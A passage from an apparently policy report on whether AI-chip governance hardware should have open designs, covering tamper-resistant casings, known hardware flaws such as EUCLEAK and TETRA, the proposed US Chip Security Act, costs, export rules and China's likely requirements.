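The case for publication is much stronger for digital logic than for physical protection, which few outsiders are equipped to test. Engineers can also prove some properties of published logic, but they cannot prove that a casing will detect every intrusion.

Level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating, requires that a device's casing be very likely to detect penetration from any direction and that the device then immediately erase its unprotected secret keys. Makers do not disclose how they achieve this, which Petrie and Aarne link to physical security favouring attackers more than cryptography does. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, which could be because they are well engineered or because few people have tried.

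A high rating can also cover less than a buyer assumes. The IBM 4758, a security processor used by banks, earned the highest rating for physical tamper resistance. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, attackers still broke it easily by looking at the software running on it, which the evaluators had not examined.

Designers could publish the logic and keep some details of the casing secret. In his textbook, Anderson calls a partly published design "semi-open" and gives nuclear command and control as an example. He also accepts that secrecy sometimes works in hardware, since a secret algorithm built into a smart card's circuits can force attackers to spend much more on reverse engineering.

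But if every device has the same secret casing, State A has to reverse engineer it only once. In the earlier example, State A hid its violation by silencing 3,300 chips. If reverse engineering the casing cost, for illustration, $10 million, that would be only about $3,000 per chip. If the casing varied from one device to the next, and each chip therefore took two extra days, a single laboratory would need 6,600 extra days, or about 18 years.

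Petrie and Aarne describe components that could vary from device to device. A conductive mesh in the casing wall would have slightly different electrical properties in each device, and the device could derive a key from them, so that opening the casing would destroy the key. Cooling air could pass through a metal foam whose particular shape the device senses by radio. Everyone could know how such a casing worked without knowing the measurements of any particular one, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers. However, deriving a key from the mesh might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the casing would probably need active sensors as well.

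States would not have to treat every part of the device alike.

| Part | Treatment | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, firmware and update rules | Publish | Both states can check them |
| Casing materials, types of sensor, and what triggers a shutdown | Publish | Both states can test them, but State A learns what it has to defeat |
| Mesh properties or sensor layout of each device | Publish the method and let the values vary at random | State A can open samples and confirm that they follow the method |
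| Exact alarm settings | Withhold | State A cannot estimate the risk of false alarms for itself |
| Extra sensors | Withhold | State A cannot tell them from spying equipment |

Withholding details of the casing would make it harder for State A to trust the design, because the casing contains the mechanism that can disable State A's chips. Random variation offers much of the same protection with less loss of trust. However, random variation would not protect against an attack that worked on every variant, so a published casing would need much more testing than a published circuit before states relied on it.

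### Flaws found in closed and open hardware

Security researchers have found serious flaws in both closed and open hardware. NinjaLab, a security firm, discovered EUCLEAK, a flaw in the cryptographic library of security chips from the German company Infineon. Midnight Blue, a Dutch consultancy, found five flaws in TETRA, a radio system that police forces and infrastructure operators use in more than 100 countries. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated the trusted execution environments on recent Intel and AMD processors with an attack called TEE.fail.

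On the open side, the British computer maker Raspberry Pi offered prizes to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. *SYNFI* (Nasahl et al., 2022) analysed circuits from OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust.

| Hardware | How open it was | Time from release to public report | Could owners fix devices they already had? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon chips (EUCLEAK) | Closed, but certified | 14 years | In some products, with new software |
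| TETRA radios | Public protocol, secret algorithms | 28 years | Some flaws, but not the weakened cipher |
| Intel and AMD processors (TEE.fail) | Closed | Nearly three years for the oldest affected Intel chips | No |
| RP2350 | Open testing of a partly closed design | About five months | Workarounds existed for three of five flaws |
| OpenTitan encryption block | Open | Reported before manufacture | Not needed |

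EUCLEAK would be especially damaging in an attestation chip, because someone who has the chip for a few minutes can copy its signing key. A state that did this could sign false counts on an ordinary computer. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* reports that Thomas Roche, who found the flaw, used equipment worth €11,000, and that the flaw can't be fixed in the affected YubiKeys, which people use to log in to online accounts. For some other products, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the fix required updated software and a new German security certificate.

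About 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK. Evaluators at that level study a product's design in confidence, so their failure to find the flaw is evidence against relying on confidential review. But Anderson's textbook points out that vendors pay for these evaluations and can choose a lenient laboratory. Inspectors from a rival state would have much more reason to search thoroughly.

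TETRA is the clearest case of secrecy protecting a deliberate weakness. One of its ciphers, TEA1, had an advertised key of 80 bits, but a hidden step, known to manufacturers but not to the public, reduced it to 32. This cut the number of possible keys by a factor of about 280 trillion, and the researchers could find the right one in under a minute on a laptop. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, the head of the committee responsible for the standard, said the weakening was necessary to satisfy export controls.

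Secrecy probably did little to stop the most capable attackers. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Meijer, 2023) points out that manufacturers in many countries had the specifications, so leading intelligence agencies could probably get them from a local company or steal them. Agencies could easily get a governance chip's design in the same way if enough companies and governments handled it.

Murgatroyd defended the arrangement by saying that all the flaws except the weakened cipher were in the public protocol. That is only partly supported by Midnight Blue's account. According to Midnight Blue, one of those flaws was in the authentication algorithm and another was in the scheme that hides radios' identities, both of which belonged to a secret set of algorithms. The other two do seem to have been in the public part of the standard for 28 years, so publishing part of a design evidently does not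 ensure that anyone will examine it closely.

The same interview shows why private reassurance is hard to accept. The researchers had noticed an odd component in another cipher, TEA3. Murgatroyd said British government cryptographers had told him it was harmless, and Zetter replied that they would say so even if it were not. A university cryptographer then examined it and also thought a practical attack was unlikely. In October 2023 the committee agreed to publish all the algorithms, including new ones it had kept secret on governments' advice. ETSI (2023), the European standards body behind TETRA, said that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before widespread use. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* has since examined TEA3 in detail.

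Users of the weakened cipher could protect themselves by adding end-to-end encryption, as Midnight Blue recommended. But iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* describes flaws found later, some in one manufacturer's end-to-end product and others in the TETRA standard that are hard to mitigate.

TEE.fail affects the attestation that chipmakers already sell for AI. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack is cheap, takes about three minutes, and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. SecurityWeek explains that NVIDIA's chips are affected because their attestation depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an attestation report with nonsensical measurements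 that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The post adds that Intel cannot fix the weakness by updating existing chips and that AMD plans no firmware fix.

This case doesn't show much about secrecy. Intel (2025) repeated that its protections don't cover such physical attacks, and AMD takes the same view. That limit is defensible for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards. But State A would own the data centre, so an agreement that relied on these processors would lack protection against its most likely attacker.

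Raspberry Pi found weaknesses quickly and cheaply through open testing. Its *Security through transparency* reports that nobody won the $10,000 prize within a month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Four entrants then succeeded, all with physical access to the chip, and a hired team found a fifth weakness. Raspberry Pi paid the four winners the full prize, $80,000 in total, and admitted that it had overestimated its defences and the cost of some attacks.

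A revised chip fixed four of the five flaws within a year of the original's launch, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The remaining flaw is in a memory block that Raspberry Pi bought ready-made, which shows that an open project can inherit weaknesses from closed parts. The prizes are better evidence for inviting attacks than for publishing every circuit. They also show that a state with a much larger budget could find such flaws and keep them secret.

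OpenTitan is an example of what advocates of publication hope for. Nasahl and colleagues found serious weaknesses in an encryption block that was not yet protected against deliberately induced faults. They designed and tested countermeasures, then contributed them to the project before manufacture, when the circuit was still easy to change.

These cases can't show how often open or closed hardware fails. A flaw becomes public only when someone finds and reports it, so an intelligence agency could have known about TETRA's weaknesses long before 2023. Nobody knows how many closed chips have flaws that researchers never looked for, or how many hours people spent attacking each device. An open product may have more known flaws because more people examine it. The cases also differ too much to count together. Designers weakened TEA1 on purpose, TEE.fail uses a kind of attack that vendors never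 promised to stop, and Raspberry Pi paid people to attack its chip.

Anderson suggests a fairer comparison, between open and closed versions of code that started out the same. States could also measure their reviewers' success directly by planting errors in a product, a method Anderson's textbook describes. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors and 70 unplanted ones, they have probably found about 70% of the unplanted errors, which leaves about 30. Anderson warns that the true number is almost always higher, but states would still learn more from a rough estimate than from a list of famous failures.

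### How AI changes the balance

AI makes it easier to look for flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. Schneier expects developers to routinely find and fix flaws automatically, making software much safer. He expects a more dangerous period first, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than fixing them, and many systems cannot be patched.

Governance chips would be among the hardest systems to patch. If their designers did the equivalent of 100,000 hours of testing before manufacture, and *K* in Anderson's model is 1, an attacker would need about another 100,000 hours of testing to find a flaw. AI agents that did 1,000 hours' worth of testing every hour would need only 100 hours, or about four days. The designers could run the same agents first, but the chips would stay in service for years while attackers' tools improved. Early publication would at least let many more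 people run such searches before manufacture.

A recent result in cryptography shows the benefit of finding a weakness early. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses an attack on HAWK, a published signature scheme that was far along in evaluation for a future standard. The attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, so a key that had offered 128 bits would offer about 64 and be about 2^64 times easier to break. HAWK was still only a proposal, so nobody had to replace any devices.

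AI could also make secrecy less effective. Anderson observed in 2002 that people can often reverse engineer hardware with surprisingly little effort. If AI agents can work out a closed design from the finished chip and its firmware, λ moves towards 1, and the chipmaker loses most of the advantage of sole access to the source code.

Open projects have a different problem, because a public fix exposes the flaw it repairs. State A could study the fix and then exploit the flaw in any device that had not installed it. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, had argued that AI gave defenders the edge by helping them review code and deploy fixes faster. But by July it was asking whether open-source developers now resembled the Allied codebreakers of the Second World War, who had to act on German messages without revealing that they could read them.

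A proof avoids the race between attackers and defenders to find flaws, because it rules out a whole class of them however long an attacker searches. The usual obstacle has been the labor, since the proof for the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. AI could reduce that labor by writing proofs that an ordinary program checks. A guarantee processor's firmware would be a good place to try this, because it should be fairly small.

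Publication makes such proofs much more useful to a rival. State B could check one on its own computer without trusting the AI that wrote it or the company that ran the AI. But State B would need the code, and would have to agree that the proof established the right property. Anderson warns in his textbook that people often prove the wrong thing or rely on unrealistic assumptions.

A proof about firmware doesn't show that a circuit is correct, that the factory built it as designed, or that a casing will resist attack. Engineers can already prove some properties of circuits, and AI may make that easier too. But a proof that signatures were correct would have missed the EUCLEAK flaw, because the affected chips calculated correct signatures while leaking the key through physical signals. A proof about the calculation's timing might have caught it, if someone had thought to ask for one. To test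 the casing, states would still have to attack real samples in a laboratory, however easy proofs become.

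## Whether chipmakers and governments would adopt an open design

An open guarantee processor would be useful only if chipmakers built it and rival states accepted it. Competing chipmakers already share one kind of open security hardware, the root of trust, but their commercial reasons for doing so may not apply to a device that reports on their customers.

### What chipmakers already share

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra together in October 2022, and CHIPS Alliance hosts the project. AMD and NVIDIA sell competing AI chips, while Google and Microsoft design their own and compete to rent out computing power. Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip, so buyers don't see it as a separate product. The Taiwanese company ASPEED, for example, has built it into the AST2700, a chip for managing servers remotely.

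Google announced OpenTitan in November 2019, with lowRISC running the project. In February 2025 the partners announced that the chipmaker Nuvoton had begun producing an OpenTitan chip and that Google's Chromebook laptops would be among the first products to use it. The project took more than five years to reach that point, and its chip is much slower and simpler than a guarantee processor.

Rival companies had good reasons to share a design for the root of trust. A large cloud company buys processors, network cards and drives from many suppliers. If each supplier has its own secret root of trust, the cloud company has to review every one and write separate software to check its reports. A shared design reduces that work. The suppliers give up little by sharing, because hardly anyone chooses an AI chip for its root of trust. Google and Microsoft are also major customers of AMD and NVIDIA,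 so they had some power to get the common design they were asking for.

These reasons apply less to a meter. Caliptra protects the chip's owner from tampered firmware, and the owner wants that protection. A meter produces evidence about the owner for somebody else, and a device that enforces limits can stop the owner's work. A chipmaker that added either voluntarily would give its customers a reason to buy from a competitor.

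If the law required every chipmaker to include a meter, none would lose customers to a competitor without one, and the meter would become another part that does little to win sales. Chipmakers would then have the same reason to split the cost of a common design as they had with Caliptra. They would still have to decide whether to publish the design, and a government that trusted its own companies might not require them to.

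### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to requiring a much simpler mechanism. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, is meant to reveal when smugglers divert exported AI chips to countries such as China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would add a detailed version to the annual defence bill.

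Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The definition is broad:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from a US company, or another organisation the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
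- any other method that the department believes can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

A company could therefore comply without adding a circuit. The text also states that it does not direct the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks, a kill switch, or a mechanism that confines a chip to a particular area. None of its requirements would apply to chips inside the United States.

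The June text sets short deadlines. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the department would have to send Congress its assessment by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue the final rule by the end of that year. By the end of 2028, the department would have to assess whether to require stronger mechanisms, and could then take up to two more years to impose them.

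Support for the bill grew during 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. The OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) reports that six firms that make tracking technology endorsed the bill in June. These firms may expect to gain business from a tracking requirement.

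Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott had signalled for the first time that he supported a group of chip bills. Congress has passed the defence package every year for more than half a century.

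On 4 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Congressional leaders were expected to release the package within days, and the final wording could differ from the June text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

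The government's costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that costs to private companies would stay below the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but this estimate covers only companies that would have to supply information without holding an export licence. It leaves out what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because the law on such estimates doesn't count licence conditions as mandates.

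### Whether the industry thinks it can be done

Chipmakers' public and private statements about the bill differ. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing to require complex, unproven features could damage trust in American chips abroad. NVIDIA is a member of the association.

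Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do what the bill required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that he summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

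Foster's account comes from one supporter of the bill, but it's plausible. NVIDIA's chips can already sign a response to a challenge, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. The two statements may also refer to different things. Neuffer objected to mechanisms on the chip, whereas Foster was discussing a bill that companies could satisfy with inspections or location signals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill mandates no specific technology and that audits would suit data centres with no outside connection.

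Neither statement is evidence about a meter that could withstand a hostile state. Timing a signal to locate a chip requires a protected key and some firmware. Counting operations reliably requires new circuits, and an open guarantee processor would also need a casing that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. NVIDIA's engineers could therefore be right that a trustworthy meter is infeasible for now, even if the company can easily report where a chip is.

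A more lasting objection is commercial. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would respond to a mandate by advertising their own chips as free of tracking. He accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but worries that a government requirement would make American chips look like tools of American control. He particularly objected to a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods", which might make companies report what customers were running. Huizenga's June text doesn't use that phrase, though it would have the Commerce Department study ways to prevent unauthorised use.

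Flynn proposes more money and staff for the agency that enforces export controls. But he also observes that some countries are replacing American software with open-source alternatives because they doubt its security and privacy. Those countries might accept a mechanism more readily if their own engineers could read its design. Publishing the design wouldn't satisfy a buyer who objects to any tracking, since the chip would still report its location.

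Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. If chips had to check those licences themselves, the mechanism would resemble flexHEG much more than a location check does, and every buyer would want to know who could withhold a licence.

### Whether the law would favour an open design

Huizenga's text doesn't require the mechanism's design to be open or proprietary. The Commerce Department would have to consult the public, academics and security experts, so people who want the design published could argue their case. The text also calls for sharing information about the mechanisms "while protecting confidential intellectual property", which a chipmaker could cite as a reason to keep its circuits secret.

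The first rules would favour existing products because they would have to use techniques that were already feasible on the day the bill became law. For AI chips, that means attestation from the chipmaker, audits, and statements by companies the US government trusts. An open meter that took three more years to develop couldn't qualify for the first rules, but the department could consider it when reviewing stronger mechanisms.

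The later reviews might also help an open project, because the department would have to estimate the cost of tampering with or disabling the chips at scale. Petrie and Aarne regard that cost as a crucial unknown for flexHEG's enclosure. The department's reports would be unclassified, but the text allows a classified annex, and officials might well put the most useful details there. A rival state would then have to trust the American conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

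A device made for this law would be a poor starting point for an agreement between rivals. It would report to American officials, cover only chips abroad, and show where chips are rather than what they do. The department could also require different mechanisms in different regions. Even if the US published the full design, the system would give China no information about American training runs.

The other bills in the package could make the problem harder. Faisal reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. If China has fewer American chips, an agreement would depend more on covering chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. A meter built into NVIDIA's chips would not cover those, but manufacturers in both countries could adopt a published design.

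### What the hardware could cost

The flexHEG papers put the tolerable cost increase at 1–2%, 5% or 20%, depending on the setting. The range is plausible because buyers have different alternatives. A company with no obligation to install the device will resist even a small increase, while a state might accept a large one if the alternative were an unverifiable agreement.

Take an AI chip that costs $30,000, a round number for illustration.

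| Increase | Extra cost per chip | Extra cost for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | $300–600 | $30–60 million |
| 5% | $1,500 | $150 million |
| 20% | $6,000 | $600 million |

Designing the device would be a small part of the cost. If a cluster's chips cost $3 billion, the $30 million programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would add 1% to that. Manufacturing, cooling, repairs and lost performance would matter much more, because operators would pay for them on every chip.

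Depending on where it is placed, the interlock alone could use up the whole allowance. If a dedicated encryption circuit cost roughly as much as the computing power it replaced, Petrie and Aarne's figures imply that only an interlock at the connection to the wider network, at about 0.5%, would fit within a 1–2% limit. One that guarded the chip's memory, at about 11%, would fit only within the 20% limit, and the enclosure would add to that cost.

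An open design could reduce these costs by letting several manufacturers compete to make the same part. It could also raise them, because leaving extra room for inspection, avoiding cells that look alike and using an older factory make a chip easier to check but somewhat less efficient. The added costs should be bearable for a small processor, but much less so for an entire AI chip.

### How long older chips would matter

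Governance hardware built into new chips would not govern chips already in use. The flexHEG papers estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips. Even if that period began in December 2026, it would end between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

Displacement can happen fairly quickly because the total amount of computing power is growing. Suppose, for illustration, that the total doubles every year, that every new chip has the device, and that nobody retires an old one. After *t* years, the older chips would provide a share of

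1 ÷ 2^*t*.

That is about 8% after 3.7 years and 0.4% after 7.9 years. In reality some old chips would also wear out.

However, a small share of chips can be enough for a violation. The 30,000 chips that could reach State A's limit in about three months are only about 0.15% of the leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted. Older chips would also remain as capable as when they were made. An agreement with a fixed limit on computation would therefore have to account for them by other means, such as inspections or a device that operators could add to existing machines.

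### From a specification to a working device

Engineers can test parts of an open design in stages, long before a chipmaker agrees to build it into its chips. Each stage provides a different kind of evidence and requires a different amount of help.

| Stage | What it could prove | What would remain unknown | Help needed from the AI chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both states can agree on what the device measures, signs and sends | Whether the device works | Little, unless the rules depend on signals inside the chip |
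| FPGA prototype | The logic works and outsiders can attack it on real equipment | Full speed, final cost and physical protection | Little for network traffic, a great deal for an internal meter |
| Test chip | The circuit works in silicon, and inspectors can compare it with its layout | Mass production and connection to an AI chip | None for a stand-alone processor, though a foundry has to cooperate |
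| Replacement network card | The device can run in a real data centre with chips that states already own | Traffic inside the rack, and an exact count of operations | Some, so that the card works with existing drivers and management software |

Writing a specification is the cheapest stage, and it would show early whether the two states wanted the same thing. For instance, one state might accept a count of operations only if the report hid the exact figure.

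An FPGA prototype is the best place to start looking for flaws in the logic, because engineers can change it within hours and universities and governments can buy the same board.

Designers could learn things from a test chip that they cannot learn from an FPGA. They could make a small batch by sharing a set of masks with other customers, then give samples to both states to photograph and attack. They could develop the enclosure at the same time, replacing the AI chip with an electric heater that produces as much heat. Opening hundreds of enclosures around heaters would be far cheaper than destroying hundreds of AI chips, and would give a first estimate of what a successful attack costs.

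The replacement card is the strongest candidate for early funding because it could cover chips already in use and requires the least cooperation from NVIDIA. Traffic inside a rack would bypass the card, so states could combine it with recomputed samples, as Cankaya proposes, or require smaller groups of chips, though smaller groups would make the machines less useful for training.

Integrating the design into the AI chip would be the last stage, and no open project can do it without the chipmaker. Completing the earlier stages could still help an independent team, because a chipmaker would find it harder to call a tested design infeasible.

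Petrie and Aarne hoped flexHEG would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that now looks unrealistic for the full device. No complete prototype existed by late 2026, and even a finished chip design would need months of manufacturing, followed by testing. AI can speed up writing the logic and proving properties of the firmware, but it would still take time to make wafers and to find out how an enclosure behaves after months of heat. A more modest version is still possible in 2027, such as a pilot with network taps or a card that only reports. Amodo and Lucid are already testing related equipment.

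### How US export rules treat a published design

Publishing a design has a legal advantage over confidential inspection. The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover "published" technology and software, meaning technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Putting complete files on an open website usually qualifies. An American developer could then let engineers in China read the design of a guarantee processor without applying for a licence.

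Publishers of encryption code no longer have to notify the government if the code is based on recognised standards, but they still do if it uses non-standard cryptography. That gives the designers another reason to avoid inventing their own algorithms.

The US requires a licence to export technology for developing advanced AI chips to China, and letting Chinese inspectors read an unpublished design in a secure room could count as an export. NVIDIA would therefore probably need permission from the US government, which restricts its sales, to let Chinese officials inspect its circuits. The US could grant an exception for an agreement, but a later administration could withdraw it while the inspections were still going on.

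The exemption covers the files but not chips made from them, so an American company might still need a licence to ship finished devices. It also doesn't cover private advice that goes beyond what the designers published. Since October 2022 the US has restricted Americans from helping factories in China make advanced chips. An older factory that makes no advanced chips would be easier to use, which fits Harack and colleagues' preference for simple devices.

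For joint development, the most practical approach is to keep as much of the discussion as possible public. Engineers could publish their questions, test results and reasons for each decision, and everyone could work from the same files. But engineers might want to fix a newly discovered flaw before describing it publicly, so the parties would need legal permission for a private channel even if the rest of the project were open.

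### What happened with RISC-V

The dispute over RISC-V, an open instruction standard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that publishing a technology doesn't keep it out of politics. In 2019, Calista Redmond, chief executive of the US-based foundation that maintained the standard, said that no restriction had yet affected the group but that members abroad were worried about political disruption. The foundation moved to Switzerland in 2020 as RISC-V International.

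The move didn't end American objections. In October 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to act on RISC-V, arguing that China was using an open collaboration to reduce its dependence on American technology. Representative Michael McCaul wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. In 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was studying the risks. It also had to consider how restrictions could harm American companies taking part in international standards.

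Chinese organisations have invested heavily in RISC-V. Alibaba designs processors that use it, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has led development of XiangShan, a high-performance RISC-V core with a public design. Reuters reported in March 2025 that eight Chinese government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V nationwide.

This matters to governance hardware because both Caliptra and OpenTitan use RISC-V processors. China's investment suggests it would be willing to build on an open standard that began in the US. The same success could turn American lawmakers against an open guarantee processor, especially if its fast encryption circuits were useful in other products. The designers could reduce that risk by keeping the processor small and separate, so that they publish nothing that would help anyone make a better AI chip.

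Congress could stop Americans from cooperating with Chinese engineers, but it couldn't take back a standard that companies already have. If it did stop cooperation on a guarantee processor, China would still have a working copy of the design but no American engineers to discuss changes with. If each side then maintained its own version, inspectors would have to check the differences. An agreement should therefore settle who can approve changes before the versions diverge, and a neutral host in a country such as Switzerland could help keep a common version in use.

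### What China would want from the device

China would probably want the device to support Chinese cryptography. Its Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, lets the government require approved commercial cryptography and security assessments for critical infrastructure. The main public Chinese standards are SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. Caliptra's first version signs with American-standard algorithms, so Chinese regulators might reject an unmodified copy in an important data centre.

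This problem looks easier to solve than the dispute over who makes the chip. The device could sign every report twice, once with SM2 and once with an algorithm that the US accepts, and a report would count only if both signatures were valid. Someone who knew of a hidden weakness in one algorithm still couldn't forge a report. The device would need a second signing circuit and a second key. But both keys might come from the same random-number generator, and using two algorithms wouldn't protect against a Trojan there. Version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module standard already supports the Chinese algorithms, so a common specification can include both sets.

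Chinese officials' public objections have been to devices and restrictions that the US would impose. Regulators questioned NVIDIA over the H20, and in July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These reactions suggest that China would be hostile to an American tracker, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a device that its own engineers had helped design and that also monitored American data centres.

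Some prominent Chinese researchers have supported work on verification. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Western scientists called for research into ways for states to check safety claims by developers and potentially by other states. They wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund this research so that it would be independent. The scientists were not speaking for the Chinese government, and they did not specify what kind of hardware states should use.

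Asking a Chinese chipmaker to attach a prototype to its own AI chips would test China's interest in practice. Huawei would face the same commercial problem as NVIDIA, since its customers wouldn't want a device that reported on them. It is also on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies can send it. A published design would let Huawei's engineers start from the same files as NVIDIA's without exchanging confidential information. Each government could order its own companies to cooperate if it wanted an agreement.
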